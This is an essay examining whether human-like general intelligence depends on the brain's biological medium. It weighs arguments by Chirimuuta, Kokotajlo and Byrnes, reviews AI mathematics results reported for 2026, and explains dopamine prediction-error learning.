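A system that fails to meet both conditions is practically medium dependent. Chirimuuta uses "feasibly" to mean within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of human resources, without unrealistic new technology. She counts only the brain's cognitive capacities, so a computer would not need to repair cell membranes.

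Existing digital computers and most analogue ones meet both conditions. The philosopher Corey Maley argues that analogue computation does depend on its medium, because the sizes and positions of the machine's parts represent the quantities in the calculation. Chirimuuta's test is more lenient: a machine's function doesn't depend in practice on metal if the machine still calculates correctly when a rigid plastic disc replaces a metal one.

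Current neural network models of brain areas meet the first condition because they run on silicon, but they fail the second because they leave out the chemistry and learn at very different rates from animals. A model that included every relevant molecule might meet the second condition, but Chirimuuta thinks it would need too much computing power to run at the scale of a brain. The two conditions conflict because a more detailed model is harder to implement.

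Chirimuuta argues from evolution that there is probably no description between these extremes that is simple enough to run and detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and maintain, but a large nervous system helps an animal survive. Evolution therefore favored nervous systems that process as much information as possible with limited energy and materials.

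Her next premise is that cheap signalling makes use of the particular properties of its material. She gives the example of sending messages with an arm. If the arm has only two positions that mean anything, it conveys one bit of information. If an observer can tell *n* positions apart, and each has its own meaning, it conveys

bits per signal = log₂ *n*

so sixteen positions give four bits from the same arm. The disadvantage is that neighbouring positions are easier to confuse. The code also becomes harder to transfer to another object, since it now depends on how an arm can move.

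*The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024) makes a similar point about sheep on a hillside whose positions serve as a code. A farmer could keep the sheep on fixed paths with electric fences. Anything that moves along the paths could then replace them, but the fences cost money and power. It would be cheaper to let the sheep wander and slowly develop a code that suits their habits, but then goats could not replace them, because goats wander differently. Digital computers are like the fenced flock, since engineers spend resources to stop heat and other disturbances from turning a 0 into a 1. Chirimuuta thinks evolution worked more like the farmer without fences.

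If a simple description captured everything the brain does, many of the brain's physical details would be irrelevant to its functioning, even though they could have carried information. Chirimuuta argues that such waste could not have survived evolution. She concludes that the brain's functioning depends in practice on its physical medium, and that "human-like AGI running on digital hardware is not feasible". She thinks it would require engineering living tissue, which she considers unrealistic for now.

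Chirimuuta defines human-like AGI as an AI that has the whole integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and has them because it approximates the brain's own algorithms on a digital computer. A system that became just as capable by other means would not count. She accepts that artificial networks may already have an "alien form of information processing" that people might want to call intelligence, so she is not arguing that computers will never outperform people.

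Chirimuuta acknowledges that two earlier writers anticipated parts of this argument. In 1989 Michael Conrad argued that a programmable computer has to keep its functions separate from its material, since otherwise every new program would require changes to the hardware. Brains adapt partly by changing their physical structure, so Conrad doubted that a programmable machine could be equivalent to a brain. In 2022 Paul Thagard argued that even if thinking is computation, and so could in theory run on any material, the energy needed might rule out other materials in practice.

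The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that very human-like thought would require something like human tissue. According to a central idea in computer science, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given unlimited time and memory. Kelly points out that no real machine has either, so he argues that two very different machines won't be equivalent in real time. He concludes that equivalent thinking needs an equivalent substrate, and that complex AI on silicon would have a mind unlike ours. Kelly considers this difference AI's main advantage, because people could use it to solve problems that human thinking can't.

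Kelly is right that time matters, but this doesn't show that the materials have to match. A modern laptop can run an old console's games at full speed on a quite different chip, because it is fast enough to make up for the extra work of imitating the console. Transistors also switch far faster than neurons fire. Whether they are fast enough to imitate a brain depends on how much of its detail they have to reproduce, and Chirimuuta's argument depends on the same question.

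### How much detail matters?

The philosopher Zoe Drayson defends medium independence in a 2025 article. As Chirimuuta reports her view, critics who appeal to the brain's chemistry have misunderstood the claim. The physical properties of neurons affect how they process information, but computing means implementing a formal system, and no formal system depends on a particular material. Computing with neurons is therefore just as medium independent as computing with electronics.

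Chirimuuta replies that this gives no reason to think that the brain implements a formal system. Engineers designed digital computers to do so, but nobody designed the brain. Neuroscientists' computational models of the brain leave out details, so they don't show that the brain itself follows formal rules. Even if it does, the rules would be of little use to an engineer who needed a data centre the size of Asia to run them. If Drayson is right about what computation is, the brain's chemistry doesn't show that its computations are impossible elsewhere, but her argument doesn't show that carrying them out would be practical.

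Chirimuuta's case is weakest where it moves from the brain's economy to the importance of its molecular detail. Brains have to be economical, but they also have to keep working while cells die, proteins wear out and body temperature changes. If every molecular detail affected thought, these disturbances would constantly disrupt it. Chirimuuta does allow that the need to control noise limits how much of its material a brain can use for signalling. In an earlier review, which Cao quotes, she also observed that living systems keep their functions steady despite constant disturbance, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. This suggests that a good description could leave out a lot of molecular detail. Cao is less sure that any description at this middle level would also fit other materials.

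Chirimuuta cites Arkhipov and colleagues (2018), who found that an extremely simplified model of a circuit in the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. But we can infer little from one visual circuit about the slower chemical processes involved in learning or mood, where the details the simplified model omits are most likely to matter.

Evolution can also use a material for a function that other materials could perform. Zebrafish, for example, keep a running total of failed attempts using calcium that their cells already contain, but silicon can keep a running total too. This supports Chirimuuta's premise that brains use the materials at hand, but not her conclusion that other materials could not feasibly do the same work. Her argument holds only if most of the brain's chemistry is harder to summarise than a running total.

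Nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry intelligence depends on. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how far they can simplify the brain's molecular processes and still reproduce what the brain does. She infers how much computation a full model would need from how much it takes to simulate molecules, and leaves estimates for particular circuits to later research. But her conditions require a description that accounts for the brain's cognitive capacities, not a simulation of its molecules. If a few equations can capture how a chemical changes a neuron's behaviour over the next minute, a computer can run those and ignore the individual reactions. Human-like AGI on digital hardware is infeasible only if such shortcuts fail for a large part of the brain's chemistry, which Chirimuuta gives a reason to expect but does not demonstrate.

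### Consciousness is a separate question

Some researchers think that chemistry, or life more generally, matters for consciousness in particular. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which links consciousness to the nature of living systems. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Milinkovic and Aru (2026), whom Chirimuuta cites, make a related argument from the differences between biological and digital computation. If these researchers are right, no ordinary computer could be a human-like AGI by Chirimuuta's definition, because it would not be conscious. But this would not limit what the computer could do, because ability concerns what a system achieves. It could prove theorems or run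 a company without experiencing anything. Its success would not be evidence against Seth's view, since he distinguishes AI that is conscious from AI that only appears to be. Cao leaves conscious experience out of the argument about function for a similar reason.

### Copying a brain and matching its results

Chirimuuta's second condition sets a very high standard, since a copy has to account for every known cognitive capacity of a brain. She has good reason to set it so high, because with a lower standard almost any rough model would count as another version of the brain, and the claim of medium independence would be trivial. But someone who wants a machine to design a drug doesn't need it to become drowsy, fall for optical illusions or concentrate better after coffee. A machine could lack all of these traits and still design better drugs than people do.

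Cao discusses a related question, whether problem-solving is multiply realizable, meaning that it can happen in different materials. Some philosophers argue that it must be, because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. Cao objects that they confuse the output with the process that produces it. A chess computer can announce its move aloud, show it on a screen or push a piece across the board. This shows that a move can take many physical forms, but not that the thinking behind a human player's move could happen in any material.

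The distinction is correct, but it also limits what Cao's argument implies about AI. Chess programs beat the best human players with methods that no human brain uses. Even if human thinking about chess could happen only in living neurons, a computer could still find better moves. So the difficulty of reproducing all of a brain's capacities is not, by itself, evidence that a machine will struggle to match the brain's results on a particular task. Someone would also have to show that every workable method for the task needs something only living tissue can feasibly provide.

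Cao is agnostic, and sometimes optimistic, about machines that reproduce very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter to any one capacity than to a whole mind. Cao mentions image-recognition networks, like those that predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons, as relatively successful examples. Cao's doubts are about reproducing all the states and processes that make up a mind in everyday life.

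The answer, then, may differ across the things a mind does. *The Bases of Cognition* (Krickel, Coelho Mollo and Adolfi, 2026) includes a proposal by Coelho Mollo that it depends on what one is trying to explain. A pharmacologist who wants to know how a new drug will affect a patient's attention has to consider the patient's receptors, but someone who wants to know whether a computer can plan a delivery route doesn't need to know about receptors.

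General intelligence is harder to classify because it involves using many abilities together in unfamiliar situations. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on the brain's chemistry could argue that neuromodulators provide this coordination, and that success on separate tasks doesn't show that a machine has it. Conrad's argument suggests a similar objection, that a machine with a fixed structure might never adapt as flexibly as an animal whose brain keeps rebuilding itself. If so, digital AI would be less capable than people in some respects, as well as less like them. But that is a claim about learning and performance, which experiments on machines can test, and the difficulty of copying a brain doesn't establish it. Breadth alone doesn't seem to require chemistry, since a single language model can already translate, write software and do mathematics on chips that contain no neuromodulators.

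## Can a machine do without what evolution built?

Even if engineers can't copy a brain in full, they might match its abilities with a simpler and far more wasteful machine. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects a common argument that human-level AI must be far off because nobody knows how to build in some important-seeming feature of the brain, such as its glia or its ability to learn from few examples, which evolution took a very long time to produce. He thinks this is almost no evidence, because the brain would have many such features whether or not intelligence needed them.

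### Why evolution makes things complicated

Kokotajlo asks what the brain would look like if powerful AI were easy to build. Suppose a plain neural network would be enough if it had ten times as many neurons as a person and trained for ten times as long. Evolution still wouldn't have built our brains that way. A brain ten times bigger would use about ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to die before it reproduced. Evolution therefore favoured instincts and specialised circuits that get more ability out of fewer cells and less experience. These refinements were easy to come by, since natural selection was already acting on variations among millions of animals over millions of generations.

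He adds that a brain with no built-in preferences might be very capable but leave no descendants, because nothing would make it want to reproduce. Most of the brain's complexity may therefore serve to direct its abilities toward survival and reproduction, and contribute little to the abilities themselves.

The argument is easier to see as a sum in probability. When someone learns that the brain is complex, the odds that AI needs this complexity should change as follows:

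new odds = old odds × P(complex brain | AI needs it) ÷ P(complex brain | AI does not need it)

If evolution would have produced a complex brain either way, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds hardly move.

This is convincing about complexity in general, but less so about particular features. Octopuses evolved large brains separately from us. If they turned out to use the same chemical as we do for the same mental task, that would be only weak evidence that the task requires it. Octopus and human neurons descend from the same ancient cells and both have to save energy, so they could share a mechanism that a computer doesn't need.

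Chirimuuta also starts from the brain's efficiency, and her argument is compatible with Kokotajlo's. She argues that evolution tied the brain's functions too closely to its material for people to copy them on a computer. Kokotajlo argues that a machine can waste resources that an animal has to save. Planes work fine, for example, even though a bird that used energy as inefficiently would soon die.

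Kokotajlo thinks an objection of this type can succeed if it shows that the missing feature is necessary for powerful AI and that engineers are unlikely to find it, or a substitute, soon after they can train networks of the brain's size. In his example, an AI that learns much more slowly than people could not run a company or lead an army, because by the time it had enough experience, its knowledge would be out of date or its mistakes would have been too damaging. Two further premises are that researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn from less data, and that making networks bigger helps too little. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it, partly because he made up some of the premises without checking them. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed the energy efficiency of birds.

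### Birds and planes

Kokotajlo imagines a late-1800s debate about flying machines that parallels the one about AI. An optimist says that birds are winged creatures that push themselves through the air, so people can build winged machines that do the same once their engines are good enough. A sceptic answers that birds flap, regrow their feathers, and soar for long distances without moving their wings, which nobody can explain. The optimist's prediction turns out to be correct even though everything the sceptic says about birds is true.

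Kokotajlo guessed that the key quantity was how much power an engine produced for its weight. He began writing before he had any data, then had an assistant collect figures for historical engines. The ratio improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that the Wright brothers' study of birds and their wind-tunnel tests determined who flew first, but not in which decade.

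Extra power also makes the design problem easier. With engines a hundred times stronger, even a crude craft with a rotor at each end could get off the ground, though Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine still would not have flown. Similarly, Kokotajlo claims that designers with more computing power need fewer clever ideas to find a neural network that works. He does not claim that every neural network becomes intelligent when enlarged.

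The analogy is weakest as a guide to when AI will match people, because flight was a much better understood problem. In level flight, lift equals the craft's weight, and the engine has to overcome drag. The power it needs is therefore drag times speed, which gives

power ÷ weight = speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag)

Before the Wright brothers flew, an engineer could work out roughly how powerful a plane's engine had to be. George Cayley had identified lift and drag as separate forces about a century earlier, and Otto Lilienthal had measured the lift of curved wings and flown gliders. A craft that flies at 12 metres per second with ten times as much lift as drag needs 1.2 watts for every newton of weight, plus whatever the propeller wastes. AI researchers have no such equation. They can predict fairly well how much a larger network will improve at guessing the next word, but not how good its guesses must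 be before it can run a company. People also still argue about what would count as general intelligence, whereas everyone could agree on whether a plane had left the ground.

Flight is also only one case, and Kokotajlo knew how it ended when he chose it. He calls it weak evidence and would like someone to study other inventions that have a counterpart in nature. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from chemistry. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without a living body. Many scientists had thought that living things worked by different principles from other matter, and decades later Lord Kelvin still called life's influence on matter "infinitely beyond" the reach of science. The supplement treats Wöhler's result as part of a long run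 of successes by engineers trying to match biology.

But a list of successes leaves out what engineers have not yet matched, such as an organism's ability to grow from a single cell and heal its own injuries. Chemists trying to make urea also had an exact target, because they could check whether they had made the same substance. Flight and urea better support a more modest conclusion, that intelligence may not require neurons. For millions of years, every creature that could fly had muscles and only living things made urea, but neither muscles nor life turned out to be necessary.

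### Intricate mechanisms with simple functions

Engineers might also borrow from the brain without understanding most of it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues for this in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). The artificial general intelligence (AGI) he has in mind, which he elsewhere calls brain-like AGI, would use the brain's main learning and decision algorithms without copying its cells or chemistry.

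His main example is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. After decades of work on its thirty or so neurons, physiologists still can't fully explain how it operates. But what it produces is a rhythm, and a programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line of code, for example

output = sin(2πt ÷ T)

where t is the time and T is the length of one cycle. Byrnes expects the same of any useful circuit in the brain. However bizarre its mechanism, people can work out what useful thing it does and write a program that does it too. His reason is that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so there should be an understandable explanation of why the circuit helps.

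One line of code is not quite enough to reproduce the ganglion's behavior, because neuropeptides change its rhythms to suit the animal's situation. A program would need some inputs and a few settings, but it would still be far simpler than the ganglion's cells.

A harder case for Byrnes is a function whose purpose is obvious but which is difficult to program. Nobody managed to write good rules for recognising faces, and engineers succeeded by training networks on examples. Byrnes can answer that people need to write only the program that learns. He thinks of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a large and fairly uniform machine. It finds patterns in what it senses, does and gets rewarded for, builds a model that predicts them, and uses the model to choose actions that bring more reward. Most of an adult's complicated knowledge would then come from experience, and an engineer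 would only have to reproduce the procedure that acquires it. Byrnes mainly has to establish that this procedure is simple, and he calls his view that researchers already vaguely understand it a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

### Thompson's chip and the glia

Byrnes also uses an electronics experiment to explain why a brain's mechanisms might be so hard to follow. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a chip, whose connections a computer could rewrite, to tell a low tone from a high one. The computer began with random configurations, tested them on the chip itself, and kept and varied the best ones over thousands of generations.

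The winning circuit had just 37 logic gates, which seems too few for the task, but it used the chip in ways no engineer had intended. Some transistors did not act as simple on-off switches, and parts of the circuit apparently influenced one another through stray electromagnetic fields or the power supply. The same configuration behaved differently on other chips of the same model. An engineer would have given the circuit a clock, counted the waves that arrived in a fixed time and compared the count with a threshold. That design needs more parts, but it works on any chip and is easy to understand.

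Neurons have even more side effects for evolution to exploit than transistors do. A dendrite carries signals, but it also stretches like a spring. Glia sit next to neurons and react to them in predictable ways, so Byrnes expects that evolution made them part of the brain's computing. He predicts that removing the glia would disrupt many computations, but that if glia had never existed, evolution would have produced similar circuits with the same functions.

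Byrnes admits that he knows almost nothing about glia, but the experiments on zebrafish and fly larvae bear out his first prediction. Nobody can rerun evolution to test his second. The important question for AI is whether engineers can get the same function by other means, as they could with the zebrafish's running total.

Thompson's chip also supports Cao and Chirimuuta's view. Reproducing that exact circuit would have required a nearly identical piece of silicon. Byrnes doubts that a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to recreate a particular person, because the brain probably has too many odd circuits that depend on glia or other details. But building something that tells two tones apart is much easier than copying the chip, and he thinks building a general intelligence is easier than copying a person for the same reason.

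A reader of Byrnes's essay compared it to "Signal Processors Decouple", an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. A device that processes signals, such as a radio, is only useful if unrelated physical events don't keep changing its output, so its signals must be largely separate, or decoupled, from everything else that happens in its material. Engineers design devices this way, and Hanson expects evolution to have done the same with the brain. If so, a model of the brain could leave out most of the physics and chemistry and include only the parts that carry signals.

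Thompson's circuit, whose signals were mixed up with stray effects, is an obvious counterexample, but it only had to work on one chip in one laboratory. A brain has to keep working despite constant disturbance, so evolution favoured protecting its signals much more strongly. The protection is incomplete, since adenosine from the brain's energy supply also affects its neurons. A modeller also can't use Hanson's argument to identify which parts carry signals. The maps of the worm's neuropeptides suggest that there are many more such parts than the synapses alone, so even a decoupled brain could be very complicated.

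### The parts of the brain that may have no simple function

Byrnes is confident in his claim about the neocortex but much less confident that it applies to the brainstem and hypothalamus, older regions that regulate the body and, in his view, contain our evolved instincts. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499. Evolution would keep it because it did slightly more good than harm, but there would be no simple explanation of what it calculates or why.

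He therefore concludes that human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Researchers who study intelligence know which abilities they have to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, but to understand everything about the worm they would have to find out whether each quirk of each neuron is an accident or helps in some emergency that arises once in five generations.

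The two parts of the brain are not cleanly separated. The neurons that supply the cortex with noradrenaline are in the brainstem, and Byrnes accepts that the cortex needs guidance from lower regions, for instance to mark human speech as worth attending to. An AI built on his plan would need some replacement for that guidance, though it could differ from the human version. Byrnes thinks engineers could build AGI without understanding our social instincts, although understanding them would help make it safe.

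### Mathematics in 2026

When Byrnes and Kokotajlo wrote their essays, in 2020 and early 2021, they could only predict what machines without neurons could do. Mathematics has since become the best place to check. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, maintains a mathematics test called FrontierMath, whose hardest part is Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, often after weeks of research, and Epoch AI once warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem,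 said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a test that checks a model's final answers, not its proofs. The model can run code as it works, and it submits a short program that returns a number or formula, which a computer checks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so it is a less than ideal test of OpenAI's own models.

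Open problems avoid this difficulty because nobody knows the answers in advance. In December 2026, djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI could match the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

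It is harder to say how reliably AI solves such problems without help. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and seldom reveal how much people guided the work. They gave five AIs 68 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, with $300 of computing for each problem and no human guidance. Astra solved two and the others solved none. OpenAI disclosed some of the missing information in October, when it released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, at an average cost of roughly $100 to $1,000 each. So AI still fails on most open problems, but it can attempt thousands of them cheaply.

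It does better on research problems with fairly short solutions. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages and gave each system 24 hours without human input. Astra solved seven, and a system that academics built on top of it solved nine.

These results took more than calculation. Only about a fifth of the 372 were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer notes that OpenAI's model applied one of his favourite techniques to two very different problems, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative".

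### What outsiders know about these systems

The results are strong evidence that advanced mathematics does not require living cells. 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that OpenAI pre-trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. These chips contain no receptors, glia or neuropeptides. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's progress to pre-training, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and alignment work.

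They are weaker evidence about architecture. OpenAI stopped publishing the designs of its leading models with GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders can't confirm that Astra is an ordinary transformer. It could contain components that serve some of the same functions as the brain's slow chemical signals, whether or not its designers were thinking of the brain. Researchers can inspect the designs of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these models are much less capable at mathematics. First Proof tested a system built on one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and found major errors in every solution it submitted.

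These systems also rely partly on evolution's work. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including the mathematics their proofs depend on. The Wright brothers took some ideas from birds, but their plane did not learn to fly from records of millions of bird flights. A language model might therefore manage with a simpler design than the brain's because human brains have already done much of the work of finding useful concepts. Its abilities would still be real, but this reliance on human work might make them harder to extend to subjects people have written little about.

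### Abilities that mathematics does not test

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check many answers and proofs, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee equal success elsewhere. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index. Even in mathematics, First Proof's reviewers thought only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

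A critic could still suspect that a machine without neuromodulators would struggle to combine its abilities in an unfamiliar situation. ARC-AGI-3 tests this more closely, because it puts a model in game-like environments where it must discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%, and on 96% of levels Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester. The score depended heavily on memory. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, rather than the full state of its reasoning. The critic is therefore right that adapting to something new takes more than a set of separate skills, but in this case ordinary software provided the memory Astra needed.

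Games of this kind are still short and safe compared with an animal's life. A brain also has to control a body, notice danger while it is busy with something else, decide when to rest, and keep learning for decades. Much of this depends on the brainstem and hypothalamus, the parts Byrnes is least confident a simple program could replace. Someone else chose the problems Astra solved, and its operators supplied its power. An AI that had to look after itself for years might need some equivalent of hunger or fatigue, though it could be something as unlike the brain's version as a fuel gauge.

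## Which parts of machine learning play the role of neuromodulators?

In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that many dopamine neurons behave like the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the 1980s. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the algorithm to psychologists' models of animals, in which surprise drives learning. If a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a second cue, the rat learns almost nothing about the second one because it already expects the food.

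### Learning from a change in prediction

The algorithm gives every situation, or state, a value: the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it computes a reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner was in, s′ is the state it has just entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of the two values. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The program then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error, and this fraction is the learning rate α:

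V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a tone always sounds two seconds before some juice. At first every value is zero, so the juice produces a positive error, which raises the value of the moment just before it. On the next trial, entering that moment produces a small positive error, which raises the value of the moment before that. Over many trials the error moves earlier until it reaches the tone, where it stops because nothing predicts the tone. The juice now produces no error. If the juice fails to arrive, r is zero but V(s) is not, so δ is negative.

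In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported almost exactly this pattern in macaques. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. They didn't react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward didn't come. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues later showed that the signal can cause learning. When they used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about a second cue they would otherwise have ignored.

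The match was never complete, because a fair share of the neurons studied in 1997 did something else. Dudhabhate and Costa report that the match is clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, a deep brain region that helps animals choose actions based on the rewards they expect.

### A circuit that does the subtraction

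Recordings like these show that dopamine resembles δ, but not how the brain calculates δ. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the calculation in the pathway from the nucleus accumbens back to the dopamine neurons. Instead of using a real reward, they first taught mice to associate an odour with a burst of light that made dopamine fibres release dopamine. Neurons with D1 dopamine receptors gradually responded more strongly to the odour, as expected if their activity represents value.

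The researchers then took mice that had learned nothing and used light to make the D1 neurons fire in seven patterns, such as steady pulses, a rising ramp and a falling ramp. This amounted to writing in a value and reading out the error. When value changes continuously and no reward arrives, the formula for δ becomes

δ = dV/dt + ln(γ) × V

The first term is how fast value is rising. The second is negative whenever γ is below 1. The dopamine neurons fired more when the stimulation began and less when it ended, and during long, steady stimulation they settled below their usual rate. A circuit that only detected change would have returned to that rate. Temporal-difference learning predicts the dip because the value of an approaching reward should keep rising, so a value that stays flat produces a negative error. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, which makes the error for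 a value held at 1 about −0.63.

The formula explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it. The value of γ depended on the balance between a fast excitation of the dopamine neurons and a delayed inhibition, so an animal's impatience may depend partly on how its neurons are wired. Kauê Costa says in The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that reward learning "doesn't necessarily involve higher-order computation".

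The stimulation was artificial, and the dopamine response to the trained odour was only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. But the team also trained mice with real water and then silenced the same part of the nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine neurons then responded much more to water that an odour had predicted, while their response to unexpected water did not increase, as if they were no longer receiving the prediction. For this one pathway, a short formula summarises what many cells and receptors do over a few seconds. Chirimuuta doubts that such shortcuts exist for most of the brain. One example doesn't settle that question, but it shows that some of the brain's chemistry is easy to summarise.

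### Several time horizons at once

A learner with only one discount factor confuses the size of a reward with its delay. Take a reward of 2 that arrives in 10 steps. A unit with γ = 0.9 values it at 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, but it would give the same value to a reward of 0.78 that arrives in one step. A second unit, with γ = 0.99, values the distant reward at 1.81 and the near one at 0.77. Neither unit can recover the delay alone, but the ratio of their values can, because the size of the reward cancels out:

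ratio = (0.99 ÷ 0.9)^delay = 1.1^delay

The ratio is 2.6 for the distant reward, which means a delay of 10 steps, and 1.1 for the near one. Once the learner knows the delay, it can also work out the reward's size.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that dopamine neurons differ in this way. They taught eight mice that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while in others the response faded gradually as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second with a standard deviation of 0.21. Using a version of the calculation above, the researchers could estimate the delay from the neurons' combined responses. They also recorded 43 neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor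 towards a reward. Neurons with a long horizon in one task tended to have a long horizon in the other (correlation 0.45), so the horizon seems to be partly a property of the cell.

This could explain why people and animals discount a reward steeply for the first bit of delay and more gently after that, whereas a single γ reduces its value by the same percentage at every step. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already shown that many units with different discount factors together produce the human pattern. It isn't clear that the mice used their neurons' different discount factors, though, because these did not correlate with how the mice licked in anticipation.

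Time horizons may also differ by region. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum while rats poked their noses into ports for sugar. The chance of a reward shifted without warning between 10 and 90%. Dopamine rose less at each reward when recent rewards had been frequent, as a prediction error should. The period that counted as recent was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, which deals with movement, and longest in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. That makes sense if a rat has to judge a paw movement within a fraction of a second but a search for food over many minutes. A long horizon also has a drawback. The ventral striatum was slow to distinguish a tone that often led to sugar from one that never did, probably because its horizon included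 the rewards of later trials. When Mohebi and colleagues gave an artificial network three discount rates, it reproduced these differences.

Campbell and colleagues' estimates don't fit this gradient. Horizons were slightly longer in the dorsal striatum than in the nucleus accumbens, although the difference was not statistically significant. The species and methods differed, so it remains uncertain how horizons vary across the striatum. The size of γ is also uncertain, because another laboratory's estimate is about 0.9 per second. A reward 10 seconds away keeps less than 0.2% of its value if γ is 0.53, but 35% if γ is 0.9.

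### Does dopamine really carry the error?

Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has challenged the whole account. In standard versions of temporal-difference learning, an animal learns a little each time a cue is paired with a reward, so more pairings should mean more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played a short tone to thirsty mice before giving them sugar water. Mice needed 94 pairings before they began to lick in response to the tone when trials were 60 seconds apart, but only 8.8 when trials were 600 seconds apart. Both groups therefore learned in about the same total time, even though one had about a tenth as many pairings. A programmer could reproduce this result by making the learning rate, α, grow with the time between rewards, but the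 standard theory gives no reason to do so.

The laboratory's alternative, ANCCR, proposes that the brain waits for something important, such as a reward, and then looks back for what came before it. In this account, dopamine marks the events worth looking back from. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) confirmed one of ANCCR's predictions, that dopamine climbs steadily towards a reward only when the gaps between trials are short. Temporal-difference learning can also produce such ramps if value rises more and more steeply as the reward approaches, but ANCCR predicted when they would appear.

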